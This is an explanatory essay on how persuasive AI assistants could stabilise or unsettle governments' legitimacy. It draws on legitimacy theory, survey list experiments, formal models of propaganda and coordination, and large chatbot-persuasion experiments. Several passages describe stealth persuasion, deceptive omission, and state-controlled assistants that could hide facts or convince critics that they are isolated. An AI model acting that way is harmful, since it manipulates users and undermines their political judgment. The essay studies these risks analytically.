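# Persuasive AI assistants and the stability of political legitimacy

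## What legitimacy is and how an assistant could affect it

Political legitimacy, as social scientists use the term, is the belief among the people a government rules that it has a right to rule them. Governments also rely on force, habit and the benefits they hand out, but a government needs less force when most people believe it has that right. Many people now bring their questions, including political ones, to an assistant, meaning a general-purpose conversational AI, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people consult for information, advice and help with tasks. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had more than one billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By November the figure was 1.2 billion, and an OpenAI executive put ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*,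 2026).

If persuasive AI assistants can shift beliefs about a government's right to rule, they could stabilize or destabilize a regime (the rules and people that govern a country, democratic or not). The size of the effect depends on what counts as legitimacy and on the many steps between one person's conversation and the fate of a government.

### Belief in a right to rule

The modern idea of legitimacy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) observed that people obey out of custom, affection or material advantage, but he thought these motives too unreliable to sustain a system of rule by themselves. Every such system therefore also tries to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. This belief can rest on legality, where people accept the rules and the right of whoever holds office under them. It can also rest on tradition,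 or on charisma, meaning devotion to one exceptional person.

Weber described what people believe, without asking whether they are right. Most philosophers ask whether power is justified, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive concept of legitimacy from a normative one. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in social philosophy, distinguishes between asking why people put up with others' power over them and asking whether they should. In the descriptive sense, a brutal government can be legitimate if people widely believe in its right to rule, and a just government can lack legitimacy if they don't.

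The political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber's account leaves out the standards people use to judge power. On Beetham's view, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, power is legitimate when people's own beliefs about what justifies power would justify it. If most citizens think a government justifies its power by making them richer, an assistant's answer about last year's economic growth bears on that government's legitimacy, even if neither the user nor the assistant mentions a right to rule.

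Legitimacy differs from both approval of a government and obedience to it. A voter may despise the president and still accept that the election settled who governs. The political scientist David Easton called this diffuse support, a reserve of goodwill that lets people tolerate decisions they oppose. Specific support is shorter-lived and depends on what the government has recently delivered. People can also obey and publicly support a regime without thinking it legitimate. Gerschewski (2018), in *Legitimacy in Autocracies*, cross-tabulated what people believe about a regime with how they behave toward it, and one cell holds people who oppose the regime but act as if they favoured it. The standard example is Syrians under Hafiz al-Asad, who performed a reverence for the leader that they did not feel. Coup plotters who approve of the form of government but want to run it themselves also fit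 in the table, so believing a regime is legitimate does not guarantee obedience.

Surveys in China have found these attitudes diverging. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, questioned about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and roughly as many others that November. When asked directly in June, 94 per cent supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91 per cent said that the government worked for the people, and 86 per cent called China's system of government the best they could think of. The researchers also used the same statements in a list experiment, which lets people agree with a sensitive statement without revealing that they do. People in one group see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group does the same with those three statements plus the sensitive one. Because people are assigned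 to the groups at random, the difference between the two average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement.

When the list hid individual answers, support for Xi fell to between 65 and 70 per cent, and belief that the system is best fell to just over 50 per cent. Nearly 40 per cent agreed that fear of the consequences would keep them from protesting. It seems that some people supported Xi without thinking the system was the best available, and that many refrained from protesting for reasons unrelated to the government's right to rule. The gap between support for Xi and belief in the system may partly be an artefact. Support fell furthest on the question that implicated Xi least, which Carter and colleagues read as a sign that some respondents still hid their views in the list.

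People can also trust a government without supporting one of its policies. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, ran list experiments in China in the spring of 2018, just after the country removed its presidential term limit. About 77 per cent of their online sample trusted the central government. Among respondents who took a side on the term limit when asked directly, the list experiment put support for removing it at about 37 per cent, though the margin of error was wide enough to include a majority. Neither survey asked people directly whether the government has a right to rule. Trust is mostly a judgment of competence and good faith. Calling a system the best available is closer to calling it legitimate, but not quite the same.

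### An assistant compared with television, search and social media

Unlike a television broadcast, which addresses everyone at once, an assistant can answer each person's questions, and people use it that way. Across 45 markets, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that follow-up questions were the most common use among people who get news from these systems, at 42 per cent. A third asked how reliable a news source was. That use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor, so in some places people already use assistants to judge the rest of the media.

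The conversation is also private, at least from neighbours and colleagues, whereas a person who asks a foolish or disloyal question on social media can suffer for it because other people see it. The conversation may not be private from the provider, or from a government that can compel the provider to share it.

People use assistants for recipes, tax forms, homework and emotional support, and politics can come up in any of these conversations. A search engine covers as many topics, but it has traditionally returned a page of competing links, whereas an assistant returns one finished answer. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9 per cent of respondents use assistants for news and 4 per cent always or often click through to the original source, so more than half of those users do not regularly see the article behind the answer.

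Finally, one provider controls how an assistant behaves in millions of conversations. It does this through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant with set behaviour, and through the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that users normally do not see. A change to either alters the assistant's answers in all these conversations at once. A state broadcaster has similar reach, but anyone can record the evening news and complain about it. Nobody outside the company sees everything an assistant has told its users, so researchers rely on audits, in which they put the same questions to one or more assistants and compare the answers. The worry is greatest for a state-controlled assistant, one whose political answers a government can dictate through law, licensing or ownership.

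### Three routes to a changed belief

If a user asks why the local hospital closed, the assistant might argue that the government was right or wrong to close it, which is persuasion toward a side. It might instead mention, without arguing for anything, that an auditor had found money missing from the hospital's budget, which the user hadn't known. Or it might give a fluent account of falling patient numbers and omit the auditor's finding.

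These routes need different evidence. Experiments in which a machine argues a case measure persuasion toward a side, but they reveal little about how people respond when they first learn a suppressed fact. Research on people who gained access to uncensored information is a better guide to that response. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018), for example, reports a field experiment that gave people in China a way around the country's internet controls. Omission is the hardest route to study because the user has no reaction to measure. Researchers can audit answers for what is missing, but they can only guess what a person would have believed after reading the full answer, unless an experiment gives that answer to someone else.

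Persuasion also differs from manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as changing minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. For example, an assistant that openly argues for a tax reform is persuading if its figures are accurate and manipulating if it invented them.

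Stealth persuasion and omission are harder to classify. In stealth persuasion, an assistant slips arguments into a conversation about something else without telling the user, whereas in overt persuasion the whole purpose of the conversation is to change the user's mind on a stated subject. The stealthy arguments may be sound, and the user could inspect them, but has no reason to because their purpose is hidden. This deception about purpose seems enough to make stealth persuasion manipulation on Simon's definition. Omission gives the user no reasons at all. An open refusal to discuss the hospital at least alerts the user that there is something to look for elsewhere, but a partial answer that passes for a complete one does not. If legitimacy is a fact about beliefs, all of these methods count equally when they work, though the differences between them matter for judging the people who run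 the system.

### From a conversation to a regime

Before conversations can unsettle a regime, six things have to happen, and a different kind of study bears on each.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | People consult the assistant | Usage surveys, company figures |
| Topic | Politics comes up, and the assistant responds to it | Surveys, studies of real conversations, audits |
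| Acceptance | The user believes what the answer conveys | Randomised experiments |
| Duration | The new belief outlasts the conversation | Follow-up surveys of the same people |
| Spread | Others learn that minds have changed | Formal models, studies of social networks and protest |
| Action | Citizens or rulers behave differently | Field experiments, election and protest data, the record of government policy |

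An assistant's effect on public opinion shrinks at each step between using it and being lastingly persuaded. If half of a population used an assistant, politics came up for half of those users, half of those accepted the message and half of those still believed it a year later, one person in sixteen would have changed their mind. A shift of that size could decide a close election but might have no effect on a dictatorship.

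Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. This is a serious obstacle for a campaign's own chatbot, which has to draw people into talking about politics. The Reuters Institute figures seem to support him, with 10 per cent of people using assistants for news in a given week and 1 per cent calling them their main source. But people who come to an assistant for other tasks are already paying attention to it, and its answer to a question about a visa or a history essay can include political content even if they never read the news. The survey therefore probably understates how often politics comes up.

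The most serious doubts are about whether changes of mind spread and lead to action. The political scientist Adam Przeworski dismissed legitimacy as an explanation of stability on the ground that "isolated individuals do not shake political orders", a remark that Gerschewski cites as one of the severe challenges to the concept. On this view, only organised interests matter, and even a million private changes of mind have no effect until people can find one another. This is difficult because people hide their real political views in public when the opposite view seems to prevail or the truth is dangerous, a habit the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. The privacy of an assistant makes people more willing to ask questions, but it also hides any resulting change of mind from everyone else.

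Weber partly answers Przeworski. He conceded that a ruler who is sure enough of dominance can drop even the pretence of legitimacy toward helpless subjects, but he held that the basis on which the ruler's own staff accept the ruler still shapes the whole structure of rule. Officials, police and soldiers are already organised, and they use assistants too, so a small shift in their views of the ruler's legitimacy could matter more than a large one in the general population.

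Conversations with an assistant can threaten a regime only if every link in the chain holds, whereas a government can prevent change by breaking just one, for instance by keeping certain subjects out of the assistant's answers. Assistants may therefore help to preserve governments even if the evidence that they can topple them is weak.

### How to read the experiments

Most of what researchers know about acceptance comes from experiments. For example, researchers might randomly assign 1,000 of 2,000 volunteers to a chatbot (a system built for one study or campaign) that argues for their country's form of government. The other 1,000, the control group, get a chatbot that talks about cooking. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody measured. Comparing users of assistants with non-users would be misleading because the users differ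 from the start. The Reuters Institute found that people at either political extreme get news from assistants more often than average.

Afterwards, 45 per cent of the first group agree that the government has a right to rule, against 40 per cent of the control group. The effect is 5 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. In relative terms, agreement is an eighth higher, which sounds like a larger effect. Suppose everyone also rates the form of government from 0 to 100, and the first group averages 54 and the control group 50. Researchers often report this as a shift of 4 percentage points too, although it is a difference in average ratings rather than in the share of people who hold a view.

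Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how widely people's opinions already differ. The standard deviation measures that spread; in many populations, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the chatbot moved opinion by 4/25, or 0.16 standard deviations. Expressing effects this way lets us compare studies that used different scales.

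Now suppose that only 500 of the 1,000 people assigned to the political chatbot ever opened it. The 4-point difference still compares everyone assigned to the chatbot with everyone in the control group, so it is called the intent-to-treat effect. If the chatbot did nothing to those who never opened it, then talking to it moved the 500 who did by 8 points on average, while offering it moved the whole group by only 4. The two effects can differ greatly in practice. In Chen and Yang's experiment, free access alone did not lead people to seek out politically sensitive information.

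## What theory says about beliefs and the survival of governments

Formal theorists are divided over Przeworski's objection that isolated individuals do not shake political orders. Some model dictatorships that last because most people think well of them. Others model dictatorships that last even though most people want them gone, because nobody wants to act first. The difference matters for AI assistants. A government that depends on its reputation is in danger as soon as enough people learn something bad about it. If people already want the government gone, changing more minds may do nothing, and the ruler is in danger when they learn that others want the same.

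### Governments that depend on being thought competent

Stalin and Mao ruled largely by fear, and they wanted people to know about their violence. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) describe a newer type of ruler, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore or Alberto Fujimori in Peru, who holds elections, hides most of the violence and talks about economic growth. They call this informational autocracy, a dictatorship that survives mainly by convincing people that it is competent.

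*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a ruler who is either competent or incompetent. A small informed elite knows which, but the public has to infer it from its own living standards, state propaganda and what the elite says in independent media. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it revolts. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying the elite's silence or equipping the police, but this spending lowers the living standards by which the public judges the ruler. Visible repression also suggests that the ruler is incompetent, since a competent ruler should not need it.

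The decline in open violence is well documented. Of the dictators who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62 per cent averaged more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s. Guriev and Treisman also looked for the gap in knowledge between elite and public. They used Gallup polls from more than 120 countries between 2006 and 2017 and counted people with a completed higher education as the elite. Graduates and everyone else gave the same answers about media freedom where the press is free, but graduates were less likely to call the media free where it is heavily censored, by up to almost 8 percentage points. Graduates in authoritarian states also approved of their leaders less than other people did, although they were more satisfied with their lives.

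A degree is a rough measure of being informed, and graduates may just be more willing to criticise a government to a pollster. Still, the gap between graduates and others is what the theory predicts. In the model, informational autocracy is possible only while the informed group is small enough to silence and the state can dominate the media. An assistant that tells a shopkeeper what only journalists and officials used to know enlarges the informed group. But if the state dictates the assistant's answers, the assistant helps it dominate the media.

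### Hidden discontent and sudden revolt

Guriev and Treisman stress that some autocrats are genuinely popular, so many citizens could resist but "do not want to". The list experiments in China partly support this view, but explaining why some people only pretend to support the government requires a different theory.

Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people choose which side to support publicly by how the choice affects them personally, because one person's stand almost never decides who governs. Siding with the stronger camp brings rewards and avoids punishment, but people lose some self-respect when they hide their real preference. Each person therefore has a threshold, the size the opposition must appear to reach before speaking out against the government becomes worthwhile. The more someone dislikes the government, the lower their threshold is.

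Small differences in thresholds can have large effects. The classic example comes from Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a crowd of 100, one person will riot unprompted, another will riot once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person with a threshold of one is replaced by someone with a threshold of two, only the instigator riots, even though the crowd is otherwise identical. Real crowds are probably less sensitive to such changes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity, presumably because someone who joins on impulse can fill the gap.

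In Kuran's model, private discontent is necessary for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. In one of his cases, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, fully shares the opposition's aims. If people came to believe that more than 15 per cent had joined the opposition, everyone would join. But everyone expects nobody to join, so nobody does, and the government has unanimous public support. In another case, too few people privately want change, and even a large reduction in the penalties for dissent produces an open opposition of only 5 per cent.

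This would explain why revolutions surprise the people with the most at stake. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. The theory fits these facts well, but it is hard to test in advance because, according to the theory, people conceal the quantities that decide the outcome.

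### Knowing that others know

The discontented fifth in Kuran's example lacks common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Rational Ritual*, by Chwe, uses the example of an anti-government protest that each person wants to join only if enough others do. Even if a message calling for the protest reaches everyone, it will work only if each person also knows that it has reached the others.

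If a minister caught taking bribes confesses on live television to a million viewers, each viewer knows that many others saw it. If a million people instead learn of the bribes by asking an AI assistant at home, each of them may think that hardly anyone else knows. Their opinion of the minister is equally low in both cases, but only the television viewers can be confident that many others share it.

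An assistant could change what people think others know or believe in two ways. First, it could tell them what others think. An assistant that reported the results of the Chinese list experiments would give users an estimate of how many of their neighbours are pretending to support the government, and in Kuran's model a change in that estimate can set off a revolt. Second, if everybody knows that a popular assistant gives the same answer to everyone who asks about last year's election, each user can infer that many others have read it. Personalised answers would weaken that inference.

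### A worked model of persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a government can persuade rational people even when they know it spreads propaganda. The paper's example has a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers apply to a state and its citizens.

Citizens start out thinking that the government is competent with probability 0.3, and each of them supports it if that probability is 0.5 or more. Without further news, nobody supports it. The state sets up a reporting system, such as a statistics office and a broadcaster, whose rules everyone knows. If the reports were always truthful, the government would win support 30 per cent of the time. If they always read "competent", they would carry no information and the government would never win support. The state does best with a system that reports "competent" whenever that is true and 3/7 of the time when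 it is false.

True favourable reports then occur with probability 0.3, and false ones with probability 0.7 × 3/7, which is also 0.3. A citizen who sees a favourable report therefore puts the probability that the government is competent at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough to support it. The government wins support 60 per cent of the time, although everyone knows that it is competent only 30 per cent of the time and that the state designed the system to flatter it. If false reports were any more frequent, the probability would fall below 0.5 and citizens would no longer support the government, even after a favourable report.

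If an independent assistant tells a share *q* of citizens the truth, support changes only after a false favourable report, when those citizens withdraw theirs. When the government is competent, everyone already supports it, and when the state has reported "incompetent", nobody does. Average support is therefore 0.3 + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.6 − 0.3*q*.

Finally, add a threshold: the regime falls if more than 40 per cent of citizens withdraw their support.

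| Situation | Probability | Support with no assistant | Support at *q* = 0.3 | Support at *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, reported as competent | 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Incompetent, reported as competent | 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 50% (regime falls) |
| Incompetent, reported as incompetent | 0.4 | 0% (regime falls) | 0% (regime falls) | 0% (regime falls) |
| Average support | | 60% | 51% | 45% |
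| Chance that the regime survives | | 60% | 60% | 30% |

Going from no assistant to *q* = 0.3 lowers average support for the government by 9 points but does not reduce its chance of survival. That chance halves between *q* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, although support falls by only 6 more points. The entire drop in the chance of survival occurs when the informed share passes 40 per cent. A researcher who measured only average opinion would see a steady decline and could not tell which part of it endangered the government.

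### When the assumptions fail

The calculation holds the informed share fixed, but in reality people talk to each other. At *q* = 0.3 the regime survives, but if the informed convince slightly more than one in seven of the others, withdrawals pass 40 per cent and it falls. The informed share can also be much smaller than the share with access, as Chen and Yang's experiment in China showed. If half the population can consult the assistant but only half of those ever ask about the government, *q* is 0.25 and the regime survives.

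The calculation also assumes that the state cannot adapt. Changing its propaganda would not help against a perfectly truthful assistant, because the people the assistant reaches no longer listen to the state. It would have to reduce the share of people the assistant reaches, though not to zero. Cutting *q* from 0.5 to 0.4 restores the regime's full 60 per cent chance of survival, so a block that many people evade, or a domestic assistant that most people find more convenient, may be enough.

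The state has another option if the assistant is fallible, which is to lie less often. Suppose every citizen consults an assistant that is right three times in four, with its errors scattered at random among users. The state's favourable reports leave citizens believing that the government is competent with a probability of exactly 0.5, so any contrary answer makes them withdraw their support. After a false report, three quarters of citizens hear the truth and withdraw, so the government survives only when it is competent, which is 30 per cent of the time. Now suppose the state issues a favourable report 1/7 of the time when the government is incompetent, instead of 3/7. A favourable report then raises the probability of competence to 0.75, and a contrary answer from the assistant lowers it only to 0.5. Everyone who hears a favourable report keeps supporting the government, so the assistant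 has made propaganda more honest without turning anyone against the government, which now survives 40 per cent of the time.

A less visible assumption is that the state follows its own reporting rules. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal a finding, which suits a prosecutor with a legal duty to disclose evidence better than a minister who can influence the broadcaster. They show that without this commitment the sender can do no better and may do worse. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines partial commitment, using the example of a central bank that sometimes reports by its official rules and sometimes releases whatever the leader wants. Suppose that the state's reports are honest half the time, and that the other half of the time a minister makes them read "competent" regardless. A false favourable report then has probability 0.35 and a true one 0.3,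 so citizens who see a favourable report put the probability that the government is competent at 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. That is too low for anyone to support the government, even when it is competent.

A competent government in that position would benefit from an assistant it does not control. People the assistant reaches learn that the government is better than they thought. Once the assistant has reached 60 per cent of the population, no more than 40 per cent withhold support and the regime survives. The government cannot get this benefit from an assistant that people think it has captured. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) finds a similar asymmetry in the actions governments take to deter an attack, which help a government in a strong position and harm one in a weak position when people's own information is poor.

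Above all, the calculation assumes that people who change their minds also withdraw their support. If each person in the informed half of the population will speak out only when they expect a tenth of the country to do so, and all of them expect silence, the regime survives at *q* = 0.5. It would survive even at *q* = 1. This dependence on what others do also makes the mathematics harder. Kamenica and Gentzkow can extend their results to many citizens if each cares only about their own choice, or if the state can speak only in public. Their method does not extend easily to people who care what others do and receive private messages, as potential rebels with an AI assistant would.

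### Strength, manipulation and the volume of information

Would-be rebels need to know how strong the regime is as well as how good it is. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) models a regime that falls if enough citizens join an uprising, but citizens are unsure how many that would take. The regime can spend resources to look stronger than it is. Citizens know this and discount what they hear, but an earlier version of the paper, *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (Edmond 2007), found that even rational citizens may misjudge how much manipulation there has been.

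Edmond's model separates the quantity of information from its reliability. A large enough quantity improves the regime's chances of survival. One possible explanation is that people who have a lot of information rely on it more, including the part the regime has doctored. Greater reliability reduces those chances, and in the 2011 version Edmond found that a given percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same increase in quantity. If both rise by 10 per cent, the regime is worse off. If quantity rises by 30 per cent and reliability by 10 per cent, the regime should be better off, at least if the changes are small enough for the two-to-one ratio to hold.

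AI assistants can check a rumour against several sources, but they can also fill the internet with fluent text at almost no cost. A state that used them to produce such text while restricting their use for checking rumours would be on the favourable side of Edmond's trade-off.

*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) gives the regime even more freedom, letting it commit to any information policy to disrupt coordination against it. An assistant that answers each person separately would suit that purpose. Suppose half the population knows that the government is incompetent, and the government falls if more than 40 per cent of the population withdraws its support. A state-controlled assistant could persuade a quarter of these critics that almost nobody agrees with them, without changing anyone's opinion of the government. If those people then stay at home, only 37.5 per cent of the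 population withdraws its support and the government survives.

### Why some rulers leave the media partly free

Although controlling information is valuable to rulers, many don't control all of it, and the reasons bear on how they will treat assistants. In *Government control of the media*, Gehlbach and Sonin (2014) find that media bias and state ownership increase when a government wants to mobilise people, meaning to get them to act in ways that serve its aims but not necessarily their own interests. In the 2008 draft, they also find that a large advertising market reduces bias in both state and private media, because propaganda drives away the audience that advertisers pay for. However, a large market also gives the government more reason to nationalise private outlets when it can take their advertising revenue as well as control their content.

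Advertising may restrain bias less in assistants than in newspapers. Readers buy a newspaper for its news, so they have reason to drop it if the news is slanted. Someone who uses an assistant for tax forms and homework has little reason to drop it if its answers about the president are bland or slanted, and may never notice that they are.

Free media also help a ruler learn what officials are doing. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, argue that a dictator without competitive elections needs another way to tell good bureaucrats from bad ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, points out that a secret service can collude with the people it is supposed to watch. Newspapers are harder to corrupt, but they may also help citizens coordinate against the ruler. A dictator living on oil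 revenue needs a capable bureaucracy less, and so has less reason to take that risk. Using data that follow countries over time, Egorov and colleagues found that media are less free in oil-rich economies, especially non-democratic ones.

A state-controlled assistant might let a ruler escape this dilemma. People would tell it about bribe-taking clerks and empty clinics, the ruler could read the complaints, and no citizen would see anyone else's. The ruler would get much of the information that a free press supplies, without the common knowledge that comes with it. This would work only if people kept confiding in the assistant while knowing that the state can read what they say. The ruler would also have to be able to trust whoever compiles the complaints, which is the secret service problem again.

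### What the models predict

These models are too simple to forecast the fate of any particular government, but they do say what to look for in the evidence.

Small average effects on beliefs should not be dismissed, or assumed to add up to a revolution. The effect of a 2-point shift can be calculated in an election, because everyone knows what share of the vote is needed to win, but nobody in a dictatorship, including the dictator, knows how far beliefs must shift before the government falls. A persuasion experiment can show how far beliefs move, but the same 2-point shift may have no effect on a dictatorship or may bring it down.

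Coordination theories predict that people who gain access to uncensored information will change their beliefs more than their public behaviour, unless they also learn what others think. If isolated people regularly protested after learning damaging facts, without any sign that others would join them, that would be strong evidence against these theories.

Accurate information should raise trust in a government that performs better than its citizens believe, and lower it where propaganda has worked. An assistant that lowers trust in every government it discusses is therefore more likely to have a negative slant than to be merely informing people.

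Theory predicts that rulers will want to control assistants before there is any proof that assistants threaten them, because an incompetent government gains most from control. In the worked example, an incompetent government has no chance of surviving when half the population hears the truth, and a 3/7 chance when nobody does. Control should often be partial and hard to notice, because reaching most people is enough and an assistant that always praises the government persuades no one. It should be heaviest where a government needs to mobilise its people or can manage without a capable bureaucracy.

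## How far one conversation moves political views

In the past two years, researchers have run very large experiments on overt persuasion, in which a chatbot argues for a candidate, policy or cause and people rate their views before and after. The average shift is a point or two on a 100-point scale where opinions are settled and can exceed 10 points where they are not. Most of the shift disappears within months. The experiments took place in democracies, and the largest ones did not ask about a government's right to rule.

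### Candidates and a ballot measure

In December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues reported experiments from three national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages, over about eight minutes, with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump, and afterward used the scale again.

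People who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one. The same design produced much larger gaps in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The gap was 10.0 points among 1,530 Canadians who talked to a chatbot for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 points among 2,118 Poles who talked to one for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Both gaps shrank by more than half when the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

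Each of these figures is the gap between two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so a single chatbot accounts on average for half of it, which complicates the comparison with political advertising. Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the American effect at 2 to 3 points in their *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and noted that advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Changes in stated vote intention are more comparable to that advertising estimate. The share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with her chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with his. Both figures still exceed the advertising estimate, but they are before-and-after changes without a neutral control group. Participants also had to read and answer the chatbot, whereas people can ignore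 an advertisement.

In an election, both sides can use chatbots, and their effects may largely cancel out. A government that decides which assistant its citizens can use avoids this. If it replaces an assistant that argues against it with one that argues for it, it gains the full difference between their effects on citizens' views.

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, some participants also changed which candidate they said they would vote for. This partly addresses a referee's concern that an average shift of two points might not include a single changed vote, since a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view. The chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they argued for about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote, without making the other side's supporters noticeably less likely to.

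Lin and colleagues ran a fourth experiment, with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 14.8 points more favourable than those who talked to a neutral one. Support fell by 5.6 points among strong supporters who heard the case against. Among people with less extreme views, the gap between the two opposed chatbots was 22.7 points, nearly eight times the gap in the presidential race. The main reason for the difference is probably that most Americans had heard years of argument about Trump and very little about psychedelics.

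### AI against expert humans

People are not very good at changing each other's political views either. To compare AI with expert human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four studies. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a persuader, not knowing whether it was a human or an AI system, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

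The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders. They ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and selected 87 of the best. They hired professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

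| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people by about 13 points, more than any of these groups did. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. AI's lead was larger among people who initially disagreed and among those who knew less about the issue. After an adjustment for luck, the best individual human, a debater, moved people 4 points less than AI did.

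Forty-three of the debaters tried again after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points, in an analysis that compared each group with the AI in its own study. The debaters themselves improved by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

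Slowing the AI down worked much better. In the first study, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a short time. A government with enough skilled and loyal advocates could match a slowed-down AI, but it could not give every citizen constant access to a champion debater.

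These comparisons pool several AI models, and models differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In August 2025, chatbots that argued for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college fees raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage moved 13.6 per cent of people to their side, compared with an estimated 5.9 per cent for a video from an earlier study. These figures look larger than those of Hackenburg and colleagues partly because they count people who crossed into support or opposition rather than measuring an average rating.

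In November 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and participants who all began on the opposite side. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 18.7 per cent of participants, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6 per cent, Google's Gemini 3 14.7 per cent and xAI's Grok 4 11.8 per cent. The margins of error on these combined figures overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. A chatbot declined to take a side in only one conversation. The comparison with videos is less informative than the comparison between models, because the chatbot conversations ran to a median of seven turns and each video lasted no more than a minute. It may help a campaign judge what it can get from each medium, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is more persuasive per minute of attention.

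### Why an earlier review found a tie

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results varied far more than chance would explain, but there were too few to identify the cause.

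The review's search ended in May 2025, and the studies it included were older. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models from before or around the launch of ChatGPT. Seven of the 12 tested a single written message instead of a conversation, usually one of under 200 words. Short messages remove AI's advantage of writing more and faster. Hackenburg and colleagues removed the same advantage by slowing the AI down, and in both cases humans and AI were about equally persuasive. The older and newer results are therefore compatible. AI seems to be about as persuasive as a capable human when it writes the same amount, and more persuasive when there is no limit on how much it writes.

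Some of the researchers who tested the seven models had run a very similar experiment a year earlier. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared AI conversations about immigration with a video that earlier research had found unusually persuasive. It found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The conversations ran to a median of four turns, against seven in the later study, and the models were older. Either change could explain why the results differed, and no single experiment has varied the two separately.

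### What remains after months

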